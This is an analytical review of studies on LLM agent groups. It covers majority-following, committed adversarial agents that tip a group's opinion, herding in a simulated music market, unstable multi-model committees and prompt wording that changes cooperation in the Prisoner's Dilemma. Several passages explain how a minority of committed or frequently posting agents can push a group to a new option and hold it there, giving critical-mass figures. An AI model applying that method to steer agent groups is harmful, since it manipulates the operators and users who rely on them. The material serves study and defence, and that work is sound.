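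To push the group from A to B, the ordinary agents have to reach m = 0.598, which gives z = 0.284. M is then 0.245, and tanh[2 × (0.245 + 0.1)] is again 0.598. This value of z corresponds to 14.2 agents, so 15 are needed. As in the naming games, the critical mass is smaller when it pushes toward the group's own preference.

Both figures assume a group so large that chance plays no part. With only five committed supporters of A, the formula predicts that the group of 50 will stay on B, but B is then so weakly stable that a short run of chance choices could move the group to A.

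An operator could also turn the group back without committed agents, by changing the prompt. At β = 2, the group would leave B if the new prompt raised the leaning above 0.27. It would also leave B if the new prompt made the majority less persuasive, so that β fell below about 1.37. In both cases the operator could then restore the old prompt, and the group would stay on A. These results are calculated from the formula, and the researchers did not test them.

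An attacker can exploit majority-following without controlling most of the agents. De Marzo and colleagues point out that agents respond to the opinions they see, so a minority that posts more often can appear larger than it is. A platform could prevent this by showing one current opinion per agent instead of a cumulative count of all posts, which would give frequent posters more weight.

### Adding and removing committed agents

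De Marzo and colleagues tested whether a group keeps a new opinion after the agents that persuaded it are removed. They added 35 committed supporters of "biological sex classification" to 50 ordinary Gemma agents that favoured the other option. The group switched and did not switch back when the researchers removed the committed agents. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, they added 225 committed agents to a group of 50. The group changed its opinion but returned to its original one once the committed agents were gone.

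The researchers then measured hysteresis with a gradual sweep. They began with 30 committed supporters of B, reduced the number to zero, added supporters of A until there were 30, and then reversed the process. In the pair on gender, the group switched to A at a different point in the sweep than it switched back to B during the reversal. With no committed agents, the group could therefore hold either opinion, depending on which side's committed supporters it had last been exposed to. Individual agents had no memory, so the only record of the past was the list of current opinions that each agent read. Across the models and pairs, the tipping points were on average close to those the formula predicts.

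The sweep alone is weaker evidence for two stable states than it appears. After each change, the researchers let the group adjust for 50 steps before measuring. If a step is the update of one randomly chosen agent, as it is elsewhere in the paper, more than a third of the agents would not yet have responded to the change. A group that adjusts slowly will lag in both directions and produce a gap between the two paths even if it has only one steady state. The case for two stable states doesn't depend on the sweep, though, because the test that removed all the committed agents and the runs from different starting balances don't have this problem.

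The abstract refers to "small numbers" of adversarial agents. For some pairs, fewer than 10 per cent were enough, but in the demonstration the committed agents made up 41 per cent of the enlarged group.

### How long an "irreversible" change lasts

De Marzo and colleagues describe the shift as both irreversible and metastable. Strictly speaking, the shift can only be metastable in a finite group, because chance will eventually take the group back across the border.

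The formula for P(m) also determines how long this takes on average. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, a group of 20 agents stuck on B returns to A after several hundred rounds, a group of 50 after tens of thousands, and a group of 100 after more than a hundred million. If every agent updated once a minute, these returns would take hours, weeks and centuries. An operator could therefore wait for a group of 20 to return, but would have to intervene with a group of 100.

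The wait also becomes much shorter near the boundary of h = 0.27. When h is 0.2, a group of 50 leaves B after about a hundred rounds. A pair of opinions can therefore count as at risk even though a group of that size would recover from a bad start fairly quickly. The share of pairs below the boundary is best read as the share for which very large groups would be trapped.

The agents in these experiments were also simpler than most agents in use. They did not see their own previous answer, they gave no reasons, and the researchers turned extended reasoning off or set it to a minimum. Memory would probably make a group harder to move in either direction. In another experiment, adding an agent's current answer to its prompt made the odds that it would keep that answer almost seven times as high. Arguments and longer reasoning could help a group return to its preferred option, or they could make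 the majority more persuasive.

### What "misaligned" means in these experiments

In AI safety, a misaligned system is usually one that acts against human values or its developers' intentions. De Marzo and colleagues use "collective misalignment" to mean that a group settles on a different option from the one it would choose after a balanced start. A group of agents that normally prefers dogs is therefore misaligned if it settles on cats, and a group that normally settles on a harmful option would be misaligned if somebody persuaded it to adopt a safe one.

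They conclude that agents can be aligned individually and still become misaligned as a group. Their measurements do not fully support the claim that the agents are aligned individually, because they estimated h from agents that were reading a list of other agents' opinions. An agent's leaning in that setting may differ from its answer when asked alone, and in some cases in the naming games the two are opposite. The experiments do establish that testing a group from a balanced start can miss a second outcome that the same group would reach, and keep, from a different start.

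Models can also conform to a group that is clearly wrong. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes another preprint in which some of the same researchers asked models to compare the lengths of lines. Models that made no errors when answering alone began to give wrong answers when the prompt said that a group of others had done so. They conformed more when the prompt described the others as scientists or judges than as children.

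### When agents exchange reasons

In most systems of cooperating agents, the agents send each other messages and some answers are better than others. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) studied over 10,000 groups under these conditions in *Physics of Agents*, most with 32 agents. Each agent had its own persona and received messages over a fixed network of friendly and unfriendly links. In each of eight rounds, it read the latest messages, chose between two answers and wrote a short message giving one reason. Some groups answered mathematics problems and others responded to political statements.

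Groups became more accurate on the mathematics problems as they talked. With all four models in the main experiments, the majority answer changed from wrong to correct more often than the reverse. The political statements have no correct answer to check against, but with three of the four models, groups tended to drift to the political right.

El and colleagues explained the results with a rule similar to the majority-force model. Under this rule, an agent's probability of choosing an answer depends on its own leaning and the combined pull of its neighbours, with separate strengths for friendly and unfriendly links. The rule worked about equally well in a group of 64 agents that combined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its predictions are statistical, and when the researchers ran the same agents on the same question and network four times, the runs often differed in whether the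 group kept, lost or reversed its first majority.

To explain why accuracy rose, El and colleagues let a neighbour's pull depend on whether it was right. When the general effect of a link was added to the effect of a friendly one, a correct friend pulled between 11 and 17 per cent harder than an incorrect one, depending on the model. An unfriendly neighbour pushed agents away more strongly when it was wrong. They concluded that the influence of correct agents drives groups towards the truth.

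Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, reanalysed the same data and found no clear sign of this extra pull. With GPT-4o-mini, a message for the correct answer carried 1.055 times the weight of a message for the wrong one (95 per cent confidence interval 0.996 to 1.114). The other three models showed no clear difference either. Each agent's own leaning did favour the truth. If agents already tend towards the right answer, a group will improve over several rounds even when correct messages are no more persuasive than wrong ones.

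The data also cannot show whether the first majority determines the last one, because the agents chose their own starting answers. Most agents start and end with the right answer when the question is easy, and with a wrong one when it is hard. Fukushima found that differences between questions accounted for at least half of the variation in the share of agents that started out correct, and for one model almost all of it. An experimenter has to assign the starting answers to separate their effect from that of the question's difficulty.

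### Predicting the tipping point before the group runs

Fukushima studied groups of 32 agents that judged claims about the climate. He first measured how a single Llama 3.1 8B agent responds to different mixtures of messages, using nearly 32,000 separate queries. From these measurements alone, he predicted that even a small correct minority would win over the group if agents read fewer than 6.4 messages each on average.

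The prediction failed. In 1,414 runs, the correct answer won less than half the time however many agents started with it, and only 28 to 45 per cent of the time even when 24 of the 32 did. Reading fewer messages helped when few agents started with the correct answer. As the average number of messages read fell from about ten to three or four, the share of these groups that ended on the wrong answer fell from 98 to 75 per cent, but the predicted share was close to zero.

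The measured weights of the messages were accurate. The error came from the estimate of the agent's leaning before it reads anything. Fukushima had averaged this leaning over one set of claims and applied the average to others. When he used the agent's leaning on each claim instead, the same calculation reproduced the results. Stopping after eight rounds also contributed to the failure, because groups near a tipping point change slowly.

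These leanings depended on the claim's wording. The four original claims were false, and groups drifted towards affirming them. Fukushima then negated each claim, so that affirming it was correct. The groups again affirmed the claims, and between 98 and 100 per cent of agents ended up right. Negating the claim had a greater effect on these groups than giving three quarters of the agents the correct answer at the start.

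Groups of another model, Qwen3 8B, did not simply affirm the claim, and for some claims they had two stable outcomes. For one claim, the single-agent measurements put the border between them at a starting share of about 70 per cent correct. Groups that began with 20 or fewer of 32 agents on the right answer ended right at most 30 per cent of the time, while groups that began with 28 did so at least 90 per cent of the time. In a larger test with eight claims, each under two reading limits, the method predicted the correct type of outcome in 15 of 16 cases. In single agents of Llama 3.3 70B, Fukushima did not detect the tendency to give affirming messages more weight, but he did not run that model in groups.

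## Song recommendations: how the first choices steer the rest

In the majority-following experiments, an agent could change its choice whenever the program prompted it again. On many platforms, each visitor chooses only once, and the choice adds to a running count of downloads or recommendations that later visitors see. An option with an early lead then attracts more choices, which increase its lead. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage. The Pólya urn is a simple model of it in which no colour is better than another. When the options differ in quality, a good one might still recover from a bad start.

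### The Music Lab experiment

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built an online music market with 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants, most of them from a website for teenagers, chose songs to listen to, rated them and could then download them. Some entered an independent world, where they saw nothing about other people's choices. The rest entered one of eight influence worlds, where they saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads and ran separately, so the eight influence worlds were replicates.

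The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first version showed the songs in a grid, in a new random order for each participant. In the second, the influence worlds listed them in one column with the most downloaded song at the top. Downloads were more unequal in the influence worlds than in the independent one, and each song's share of them varied more from world to world. Both effects were stronger with the sorted column. The best songs, judged by their popularity in the independent world, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. *Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market* (2009) describes one world in which the top song had 81 of 834 downloads and another song had none. An equal split would have given each song about 17.

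### The same market with language models

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the experiment with 13 models. They generated 48 new songs with the music program Suno, so that no model could have learned from its training data which songs were popular. The agents received only the songs' titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and two favourite genres.

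Each agent first saw all 48 titles and chose exactly four. It then read the lyrics of those four and decided whether to recommend each one, so a song that no agent chose could not gain any recommendations. Each recommendation raised the song's count by one before the next agent's turn. In the influence worlds, agents saw the counts at both stages, so popularity could affect which songs they read and how they judged them.

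Each model had one independent world of 1,440 agents and 16 influence worlds of 720 agents each. All the influence worlds displayed the counts. Eight shuffled the titles for every agent, and the other eight sorted them by count. There were 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in total. All agents in a world ran the same model, and each acted once.

### Measuring divergence and unpredictability

Both of the study's main measures use market share, the fraction of a world's recommendations that go to a given song. Here is a made-up example with three songs:

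| World | Song A | Song B | Song C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Influence world 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Influence world 2 | 20% | 30% | 50% |

Unpredictability is the difference in a song's share between two influence worlds, averaged over all pairs of worlds. Here the differences are 0.4, 0 and 0.4, so unpredictability is 0.8/3, or about 0.27. With eight worlds, there are 28 pairs to average.

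The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far an influence world has moved from the independent one. It is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all songs, where p is a song's share in the influence world and q is its share in the independent world. For world 1, this is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.3 × ln(1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3), or about 0.13. Before calculating it, Hashemi and colleagues added half a recommendation to every song's count, because a song with none in the independent world could otherwise make the result infinite.

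If both influence worlds had ended with the shares of world 1, unpredictability would have been zero, but divergence would still have been 0.13. The counts would then have shifted both worlds in the same direction, much as large groups in the naming games reliably settled on the same word.

With 48 songs, the average share is only about 2 per cent, so unpredictability is always small. Multiplying it by half the number of songs gives the fraction of recommendations that would have to go to other songs to make two worlds match, which is easier to interpret. In the example, this fraction is 40 per cent, because moving 40 percentage points from song A to song C turns world 1 into world 2.

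### How much the first 30 agents decided

When the list was sorted by popularity, unpredictability averaged 0.0239 across the 13 models. Two worlds with the same model and the same songs therefore differed in about 57 per cent of their recommendations, compared with about 7 per cent for two random halves of the independent world. The agents' tastes were stable when they chose alone, so most of the difference between influence worlds came from the order in which recommendations accumulated.

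Hashemi and colleagues also compared two ways of predicting a song's share. The first predicts its share among the last 690 agents in a world from its share among the first 30. The second predicts its share in the influence world from its share in the independent world, which measures the song's intrinsic appeal to that model. The table gives the correlations, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

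| Population | Shuffled list: appeal | Shuffled list: first 30 | Sorted list: appeal | Sorted list: first 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Average of 5 reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Average of 8 other models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

For all 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later choices better than the songs' intrinsic appeal did when the list was sorted. This also held when the list was shuffled, except for GPT-5. For humans, early choices were the better predictor only when the list was sorted.

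The first 30 agents' choices can correlate highly with later choices without influencing them. If every agent liked the same few songs, the early choices would predict the later ones even with no counts on display. Shared preferences may explain part of the result for GPT-5, whose worlds stayed close to its independent choices. They cannot explain the result for Gemma 3 4B, because its later agents reproduced the early ranking almost perfectly even though that ranking had little to do with which songs the model preferred.

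### Sorting by popularity

Sorting the list raised average divergence by 65 per cent, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 diverged less with a sorted list than a shuffled one. Unpredictability rose in every model except Gemini 3 Flash. Herding also occurred without sorting, as all 13 models diverged significantly from their independent choices when the titles were shuffled.

People tend to choose from the top of a list whatever it contains. In the independent worlds, however, most models selected titles about equally often from every position, and only Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly preferred the top. Position alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the effect of sorting. But the prompt for the sorted worlds also included a sentence saying that the titles were in order of recommendations, which may have contributed to the effect. Hashemi and colleagues suggest listing the least popular songs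 first, which would separate a response to position from a response to popularity.

*Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) reports Hogg and Lerman's finding that an item's position affected people twice as much as social influence did. It also reviews another experiment, in which ranking increased unpredictability more than social influence did.

*Measuring and Optimizing Cultural Markets* (2014) models the Music Lab and shows how the two effects combine. The chance that the next visitor tries a song is proportional to v × (αA + D), where v is the visibility of its position, A its appeal, D its downloads so far and α a constant. Suppose two songs each have αA = 10 and v = 1. If one gains the first five downloads, the values are 15 and 10, so a visitor who tries one of the two has a 60 per cent chance of choosing it. If sorting also doubles its visibility,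 the values are 30 and 10, and the chance rises to 75 per cent. αA works like the starting stock of an urn, because the larger it is, the less those five downloads matter.

An operator can also use display order to help good options. The same paper proves that social influence increases expected downloads if the market estimates each song's quality and ranks songs by that estimate. In a market like the one for language models, an operator could sort songs by the fraction of readers who recommended them, which, unlike a raw count, doesn't reward a song for having had many readers. The counts could still sway agents as they read the lyrics, so the operator might have to hide the counts at that stage. Hashemi and colleagues tested only random order and order by popularity, so the benefit for language-model agents is unproven.

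### Whether the market corrects itself

A poor song that got ahead by luck may lose its lead once enough people have tried the alternatives. To test for this, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and calculated how well each half's ranking matched the ranking in the independent world. A closer match in the later half means the market is correcting itself.

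In the human markets, the correlation rose in 15 of 16 influence worlds. The average rose from 0.63 to 0.77 with the random grid and from 0.58 to 0.66 with the sorted column. Among the language models, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change with a sorted list was close to zero.

Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that a world of 720 agents may be too short to show a slow correction. Correction also becomes harder to see in the displayed totals as they grow. If one song has 500 recommendations and a better one has 100, the better song must gain 400 more than its rival to draw level. The test avoids this problem by counting the recommendations of the later half of agents separately, but those agents still saw the old totals. The results therefore show that early leads lasted for hundreds of agents, but not what would happen after thousands.

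### Two settings and an instruction

Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 did not reduce herding. Hashemi and colleagues repeated the sorted condition at the lower temperature with the eight models that do not reason before answering. Average divergence rose slightly, from 1.62 to 1.75, and unpredictability rose from 0.0292 to 0.0306.

Letting each agent choose 12 songs to read instead of four reduced average divergence from 1.19 to 0.75, and divergence fell in all 13 models. Agents with 12 choices presumably reach further down the list, so less popular songs are more likely to be read. Unpredictability fell much less, from 0.0239 to 0.0201, so two worlds still differed in about 48 per cent of their recommendations. This change would bring results closer to the agents' own preferences, but a designer would still have trouble predicting which songs become most popular.

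Agents told to resist their peers are also less likely to accept correct answers from them. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, showed 23 models answers to factual questions that supposedly came from other models. Reflection, the best previously published method, made models keep 7.9 percentage points more of their correct answers when everyone else was wrong, but it also made them 15.3 points less likely to adopt a correct answer after making a mistake. In a music market, such an instruction might protect agents from a misleading count but also stop them from discovering a good song that others had found.

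### Comparing models with people

Divergence among the models averaged about nine times the human figure when counts were shown in random order, and four times when the lists were sorted. However, the models and the people did different tasks. The models read lyrics, recommended songs and always assessed four, while the people listened to music, downloaded songs and sampled as many as they liked. The songs were also different, and the unsorted human version used a grid instead of a list.

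Lyrics alone may give an agent less to judge than a recording would, which could make it rely more on the counts. Hashemi and colleagues chose text because all 13 models could read it and because audio models do not always use the audio they are given. In an earlier test, three of five audio models did not perform significantly worse when noise or an unrelated track replaced the music.

Differences in taste also complicate the comparison between models and people. Even in the independent worlds, where no counts were shown, the models' recommendations were far more concentrated on a few songs than people's downloads were. People's preference for songs at the top of the list has the opposite effect on the comparison, because some of their apparent herding was probably a response to position. Only a study that gives people the same lyrics and task could settle how much more prone to herding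 the models are. Comparisons between models avoid this problem because all 13 did the same task.

### Do more capable models herd less?

In the song market, more capable models tended to diverge less. Hashemi and colleagues measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores on several benchmarks. Its rank correlation with divergence was −0.85 for sorted lists and −0.55 for shuffled ones, though the second narrowly missed statistical significance. When the list was sorted, models that do not reason before answering diverged 3.2 times as far as reasoning models.

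De Marzo and colleagues found the opposite in their majority-following experiments. More capable models followed the majority more closely, and in three model families the larger version usually had the stronger majority force. This may be because songs differ in quality and arbitrary letters do not. A capable agent can judge a song for itself, but it has no reason to prefer the letter k to z, so the other agents' choices are its only information.

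Some evidence supports this. Hussain and Nielbo gave each model questions it could answer correctly alone, then told it that four peers agreed on a wrong answer. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, more accurate models gave in less often (correlation −0.64). On SimpleQA, which tests recall of isolated facts, the correlation was only −0.17. Models gave in 71 per cent of the time on SimpleQA, compared with 23 per cent on MMLU. Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, likewise found that larger models conform less on simple tasks but are still easy to sway on tasks that are hard for them.

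These results explain why capability stops protecting a model from the majority's influence when it has nothing to check, but not why capability would make a model follow the majority more. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) tested eight models in discussions of workplace rules, social customs and similar topics where neither side was clearly right. The instructions gave most agents a private objection to the norm under discussion. Between 64 and 94 per cent of these agents did not object in public, and the rate showed no clear relation to capability. The prompt also told them that they wanted to fit in, which may have hidden such a relation. An inability to count the majority does not explain why weaker models ignore it, since De Marzo and colleagues found little difference between models in simple counting tasks.

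Reasoning may matter more than quality differences. De Marzo and colleagues switched it off or set it to a minimum when they compared model families, whereas the three highest-scoring models in the song market all reasoned before answering. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested twelve models with and without an instruction to reason step by step. Reasoning cut the conformity rate from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent. Larger models conformed significantly less than smaller ones only when they reasoned. But Hussain and Nielbo found that reasoning helped models resist wrong peers and accept correct ones only on questions they could work out for themselves.

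The results for Gemma 3 12B and 27B, two models that appear in both lines of work, are also evidence against quality being the whole explanation. Neither model reasons before answering. In the majority-following study, the larger one had the stronger majority force. It also herded more in the song market, where quality differences were available. With a sorted list, its recommendations had a correlation of only 0.18 with its independent choices, compared with 0.43 for the smaller model.

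Reasoning does not fully explain the results either. When the list was sorted, the correlation with independent choices was only 0.39 for GPT-5 nano, which reasons, but 0.67 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran without reasoning. Among the eight models that did not reason, those with higher index scores still tended to stay closer to their own preferences (rank correlation 0.57), but eight models are too few to rule out chance. A direct test would run the same models with reasoning on and off, both with songs they like equally and with songs they like unequally.

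## Committees and pairs of models: small changes in wording, different outcomes

Agents in a committee influence each other by exchanging arguments, rather than through a running count as in the song market, and then recommend a decision. Developers hope the agents will correct one another's mistakes, but later agents also read the earlier arguments, so a small difference in an early message can affect everything that follows. The wording of the task is therefore an early design choice, even if nobody gave it much thought.

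Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Chaotic Dynamics in Multi-LLM Deliberation*, tested committees of five agents on 12 policy scenarios on topics such as immigration, health and climate. Each scenario offers three options, which the agents discuss for 20 rounds. In every round, each agent reads the scenario, the last 15 arguments and a table of every agent's latest preferences. It then writes a short argument and gives its current preferences as three numbers that add up to 1, such as 0.5 for option A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. The agents vote at the end.

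### Making exact reruns identical

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, and at a temperature of 0 it always picks the highest-scoring one. Shimao and colleagues sent one prompt to GPT-4.1-mini 20 times at this setting, and the text and the stated preferences varied in 40 to 50 per cent of trials, even though the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

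The variation comes from the hardware and the servers. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that rounding can change a model's output even at temperature 0. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) recounts another explanation, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Servers process requests in batches, and a request's scores can shift slightly depending on the other requests in its batch.

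To eliminate this variation, Shimao and colleagues ran a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, on a single graphics processor with fixed seeds and settings that make its calculations repeatable. Rerunning a full 20-round discussion then reproduced it exactly. They prepared 20 versions of each scenario that differed only in wording or format, and checked by hand that each kept the original meaning. They kept everything else the same, including the instructions and voting rule, so any difference in the results had to come from the scenario text.

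The committees' final decisions changed with the wording. Shimao and colleagues measured this as decision fragility, which is 1 minus the share of versions that led to the most common decision. At a fragility of 0.60, the most common decision appears in only 8 of 20 versions. This is close to the maximum of 0.65, because with three options, the most common decision must appear in at least 7 of the 20 versions.

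### The divergence index

Shimao and colleagues averaged the five agents' preferences after each round to track how runs diverge before the vote. The distance between two runs is the square root of the summed squared differences between these averages. For example, runs at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) are about 0.14 apart. D(t) is the average distance over all pairs of runs in round t.

The divergence index, λ, is the slope of the straight line that best fits the logarithm of D(t) over rounds 3 to 20. If the distance grows by the same percentage each round, then

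D(20) = D(3) × e^(17λ)

because there are 17 steps between the two rounds.

Shimao and colleagues calculated the index for the reworded scenarios and for committees of commercial models. For the commercial committees, they changed nothing between runs, so any variation came from the servers. The table shows the commercial committees' results for one health scenario at temperature 0, with 19 or 20 runs per row. The last column is calculated from the formula.

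| Committee | Slope λ | Growth in distance from round 3 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 1.5 times |
| One model, with roles | 0.0541 | 2.5 times |
| Mixed models, no roles | 0.0947 | 5.0 times |
| Mixed models, with roles | 0.0519 | 2.4 times |

At these rates, the distance doubles about every 31 rounds in the first committee and every 7 rounds in the third.

The index measures how fast the distance between runs grows, not how large it is. If one committee's runs are 0.30 apart in round 3 and have a slope of 0.0221, they end 0.44 apart. If another's are 0.05 apart in round 3 and have a slope of 0.0947, they end only 0.25 apart. The committee with the lower index can therefore be less predictable, so an operator should also look at the final distances and decisions.

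### Why diversity has no simple effect

The roles were chair, welfare, rights, equity and security, and each had its own instructions. The mixed committees combined models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, while the others used only GPT-4.1-mini.

In the health scenario, roles made the one-model committee less stable but the mixed committee more stable. Adding roles to a one-model committee more than doubled the slope, and mixing models without roles quadrupled it. In a committee with both, the distance between runs grew 2.4 times. If the two effects had added up, the slope would have been about 0.127 and the distance would have grown almost ninefold.

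One possible reason is that a model with a role has been told what to argue for, so the models' own habits are less able to pull the discussion in different directions. Shimao and colleagues did not test this. They also gave each role in the mixed committee to a particular model, so the result might change if, for example, Claude took the chair instead of GPT-4.1. Across the 12 scenarios, the one-model committee without roles was generally the most stable, but the effect of combining roles and models varied. A designer would therefore have to test the exact combination of roles and models.

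### Shorter memory and no chair

The runs diverged more slowly in all four scenarios tested when each agent read only the last three arguments instead of the last 15. With five agents, 15 arguments cover three full rounds, while three cover less than one. In two scenarios, the agents read only one argument, and the runs again diverged more slowly than with 15. Some divergence can remain even then, because the agents still see the table of everyone's preferences.

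Removing the chair also helped, lowering the slope in all five scenarios tested, but the 95 per cent confidence interval excluded zero in only two. In the health scenario, removing the chair lowered the slope more than removing any other role, and removing some of the others raised it. The chair was told to bring the different views together and identify where members agreed and disagreed, so its summaries may have spread small differences to the whole committee.

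Shimao and colleagues did not measure the quality of the decisions, so neither change is necessarily an improvement. A committee that always recommended option A would be perfectly stable, even when A was the worse choice. Agents that remember only three arguments may also miss a good objection from the previous round.

### Near-ties between words

In a follow-up, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) looked for the points where a discussion can take a different course. They again used a repeatable committee of five Qwen agents, which had to choose between three health insurance systems. They located tokens that the model had chosen only narrowly over the runner-up, and others that it had chosen by a wide margin. They then made a single small change to the model's internal numbers at one of these points and let the discussion continue.

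Near-ties were much easier to disturb. The text changed within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 tests at near-ties (11.8 per cent) and in none of 2,560 at clear wins. Some of the disturbances were very large, but even with the two largest sizes excluded, the text changed in 142 of 3,840 tests at near-ties and never at clear wins.

Most changes in the text did not affect the decision. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai followed 15 altered discussions to the end. The text continued differently in all 15, but preferences or the decision changed in only four, three of which ended with a different decision. These counts do not show how often such changes happen in practice, because the researchers selected cases in which the text had already changed. They also did not test a single model for comparison, so the experiment does not show that a committee magnifies small differences more than one model writing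 a long text would.

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, found a similar pattern inside single models. Most changes the size of a rounding error had no effect on the model's internal result, but a few made it jump. The jumps matter most when two tokens are nearly tied. Rounding on a server can then change a word, which the committee passes on.

### Why this does not prove chaos

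A chaotic system follows fixed rules without randomness and stays within limits, yet nearby starting points move apart exponentially on average, however small the initial difference. The Lyapunov exponent is the long-run rate of this separation. For the rule 4x(1 − x) from the first section, it is about 0.69 per step, so small gaps double on average at every step. Shimao and colleagues call their index an empirical Lyapunov exponent but say it should be read as a measure of instability.

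A positive slope over 17 steps does not establish exponential growth. If the distance rises by the same amount each round from 0.1 to 0.5, the fitted slope is about 0.09, nearly the same as for the mixed committee without roles.

The commercial committees also receive fresh noise from the servers in every round. If runs start together and drift apart through independent random steps, with nothing magnifying the differences, the distance between them grows with the square root of the number of rounds. This gives a slope of about 0.051 over rounds 3 to 20. The two committees with roles had slopes of 0.0541 and 0.0519, so random drift alone could account for their results.

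No new randomness enters the repeatable Qwen committees during a run, but the reworded scenario stays in the prompt for all 20 rounds, so the runs differ throughout and not just in their starting state. Even a committee with a single basin of attraction could reach different decisions under 20 different texts, because each text could change where the discussion settles. The follow-up experiment comes closer to testing sensitivity to starting conditions, since it disturbed the model only once and left everything else unchanged, though its authors do not claim to have found chaos.

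### A persona as a paragraph or a list

Wording can also determine whether two agents cooperate. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earned 3 points per round if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector earned 5 and its partner nothing. Both agents received a persona telling them to maximise their long-term payoff, look for patterns to exploit in the opponent's play and adjust their strategy. The researchers wrote this same persona as a paragraph, as a bulleted list and as a small table.

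With the paragraph, GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time. With the list, they cooperated 23.0 per cent of the time, and their average payoff fell by 1.48 points per round. The table had almost no effect on them.

Each model also played alone against four fixed strategies: always cooperate, always defect, choose at random, and tit-for-tat. The table below shows how many percentage points the cooperation rate changed when a list or table replaced the paragraph. The figures for fixed opponents are the average size of the change across the four strategies, ignoring whether the rate rose or fell.

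| Model | List, fixed opponents | List, pairs | Table, fixed opponents | Table, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

Interaction magnified the effect of the list format in three models and damped it in DeepSeek V3.2. But it also strongly damped the effect in GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 when the persona was written as a table. Whether interaction magnifies the effect of a change in format therefore depends on the format as well as the model.

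A small difference in behaviour can grow when agents interact. Suppose an agent cooperates until its opponent defects, then always defects. Before that, it defects by mistake in 1 per cent of rounds. Against an opponent that always cooperates, it cooperates 99 per cent of the time. When two such agents play each other for ten rounds, they cooperate about 91 per cent of the time, because a single mistake ends their cooperation. If a different persona raises the rate of mistakes to 10 per cent, cooperation falls by 9 points, to 90 per cent, against the opponent that always cooperates, and by 46 points, to about 45 per cent, between the two agents.

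Interaction can also hide a difference between two personas, because a difference in how they lead an agent to respond to defection has no effect if neither agent ever defects. With the table, GPT-5.2 pairs cooperated about 97 per cent of the time, so each agent rarely faced a defecting partner. This may explain why the table mattered so much against fixed opponents and so little in pairs, though Ye and colleagues did not test this explanation.

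The comparison between pairs and fixed opponents has two weaknesses. First, both agents in a pair receive the new persona, whereas only one player does in a game against a fixed strategy. Second, an agent in a pair reads that the other player is also a model with the same kind of prompt, while an agent in the other games reads that its opponent follows an unknown fixed policy. Part of the difference may come from what the agents believe about their opponent.

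### Whether the texts mean the same

The paragraph and the list in the cooperation experiment are worded slightly differently. In the paragraph, competitiveness is a condition on gaining an advantage ("while staying competitive"), but in the list it is part of a separate instruction ("Stay strategic and competitive"). A careful human reader might also play more aggressively after reading the list.

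This difference cannot fully explain GPT-5.2's behaviour, because the table contains the same four instructions as the list in the same words. The table also adds labels, and it presents the last instruction as a matter of "style", which may have made it seem less important. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the list and the table lowered cooperation by almost the same amount, as one would expect if the wording mattered and the layout did not.

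The same question applies to the committee scenarios, because Shimao and colleagues screened the 20 versions themselves. A panel of readers who didn't know the results would have been a stronger check. The commercial committees provide separate evidence that doesn't depend on whether different wordings mean the same thing, since their runs diverged even though they all started with the same text.

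### Sensitivity without lock-in

Neither study shows lock-in. The committees stopped after 20 rounds and the pairs after ten, and the altered text stayed in the prompt until the end. To test for lock-in, an experimenter could give two GPT-5.2 agents the list for five rounds, then replace it with the paragraph while keeping the record of their moves. If they kept defecting long after the change, the early rounds would have locked them in, a form of hysteresis that some majority-following groups have shown. If they soon returned to cooperation, the list would have affected them only while it was in the prompt.

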